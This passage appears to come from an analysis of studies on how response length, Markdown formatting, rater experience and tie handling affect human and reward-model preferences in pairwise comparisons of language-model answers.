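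Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly suggest that isolating a feature made it more noticeable to their raters. They probably added to this effect by asking raters to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses". Isolation cannot be the full explanation, though, because participants in the experiment by Chevi and colleagues also compared versions of a single answer, and the estimated effect of Markdown was small. But that experiment had only ten participants, so its estimate may have been too imprecise to reveal a large effect.

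### Prompts and raters

Differences between the prompts could explain why length helped in one experiment and hurt in the other. A lawyer who asks for an analysis of a court order needs every relevant point. Someone who asks a one-sentence question usually doesn't, and GPT-4o's first answer may already have been long enough. Fradkin and colleagues also found that the effect of length varies with the prompt. None of the three studies gave both kinds of prompt to the same people, so we can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the raters.

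Bharadwaj and colleagues provide better evidence that the judge matters. They gave the same rewritten pairs to people and to reward models trained on the Skywork data. The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while the human majorities preferred it 33.7% of the time. Because the texts were the same, the difference must come from who judged them and how the researchers combined the judgments.

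Human raters also differed by experience. Lawyers with up to seven years of experience chose the answer that was both better and longer about 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with at least 20 years. Senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, or they may judge quality differently. The most senior group had only seven members, so the gap could also be partly due to chance.

How carefully people read may also matter. The lawyers' median time per comparison was just under two minutes. Each lawyer saw the same three answers in three pairs, so a typical lawyer spent about six minutes on three documents that often differed in length by hundreds of words. Many probably skimmed, and a skimmed document can look thorough because it is long. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters had to justify every choice in writing, which gave them a reason to notice that the extra words added little.

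Regressions on votes from different sites also give different results about which attributes matter. Length was the dominant factor in Arena's original style control, but on Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text and a varied vocabulary had the most stable associations with votes. The two regressions include different features, so this is only weak evidence that voters on the two sites have different tastes.

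### Ties

Fradkin and colleagues count a tie as half a win, Zilinskas and colleagues drop ties, and the lawyers did not have the option of choosing a tie. Counting ties as half wins and dropping them usually give similar results. About a fifth of Arena votes other than "both bad" are ties. If length does not affect how often people call a tie, a 60% win rate with ties counted as half wins becomes about 62.5% without them. Restoring the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped, and counting them as half wins, changes their figure for length from 33.7% to 35.5% and their figure for structure from 89.5% to 87.5%.

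Dropping ties is riskier when the attribute changes how often ties occur. Chen and colleagues note that showing a stored answer instantly could affect whether a visitor votes and whether the vote is a tie. The decisive votes would then come from different kinds of comparisons under the two conditions, even though the site assigned the conditions at random.

Forcing a choice could have mattered most in the legal experiment. Lawyers were instructed to go with their slight preference even if it felt "like a coin toss". If they saw no real difference in 27% of the pairs and chose the longer answer in each of those, that alone would produce all 13.3 points attributed to length. It would also explain why the size of the length gap hardly mattered, since a tiebreaker depends only on which answer is longer. With a tie button, the same lawyers might have shown no preference for length.
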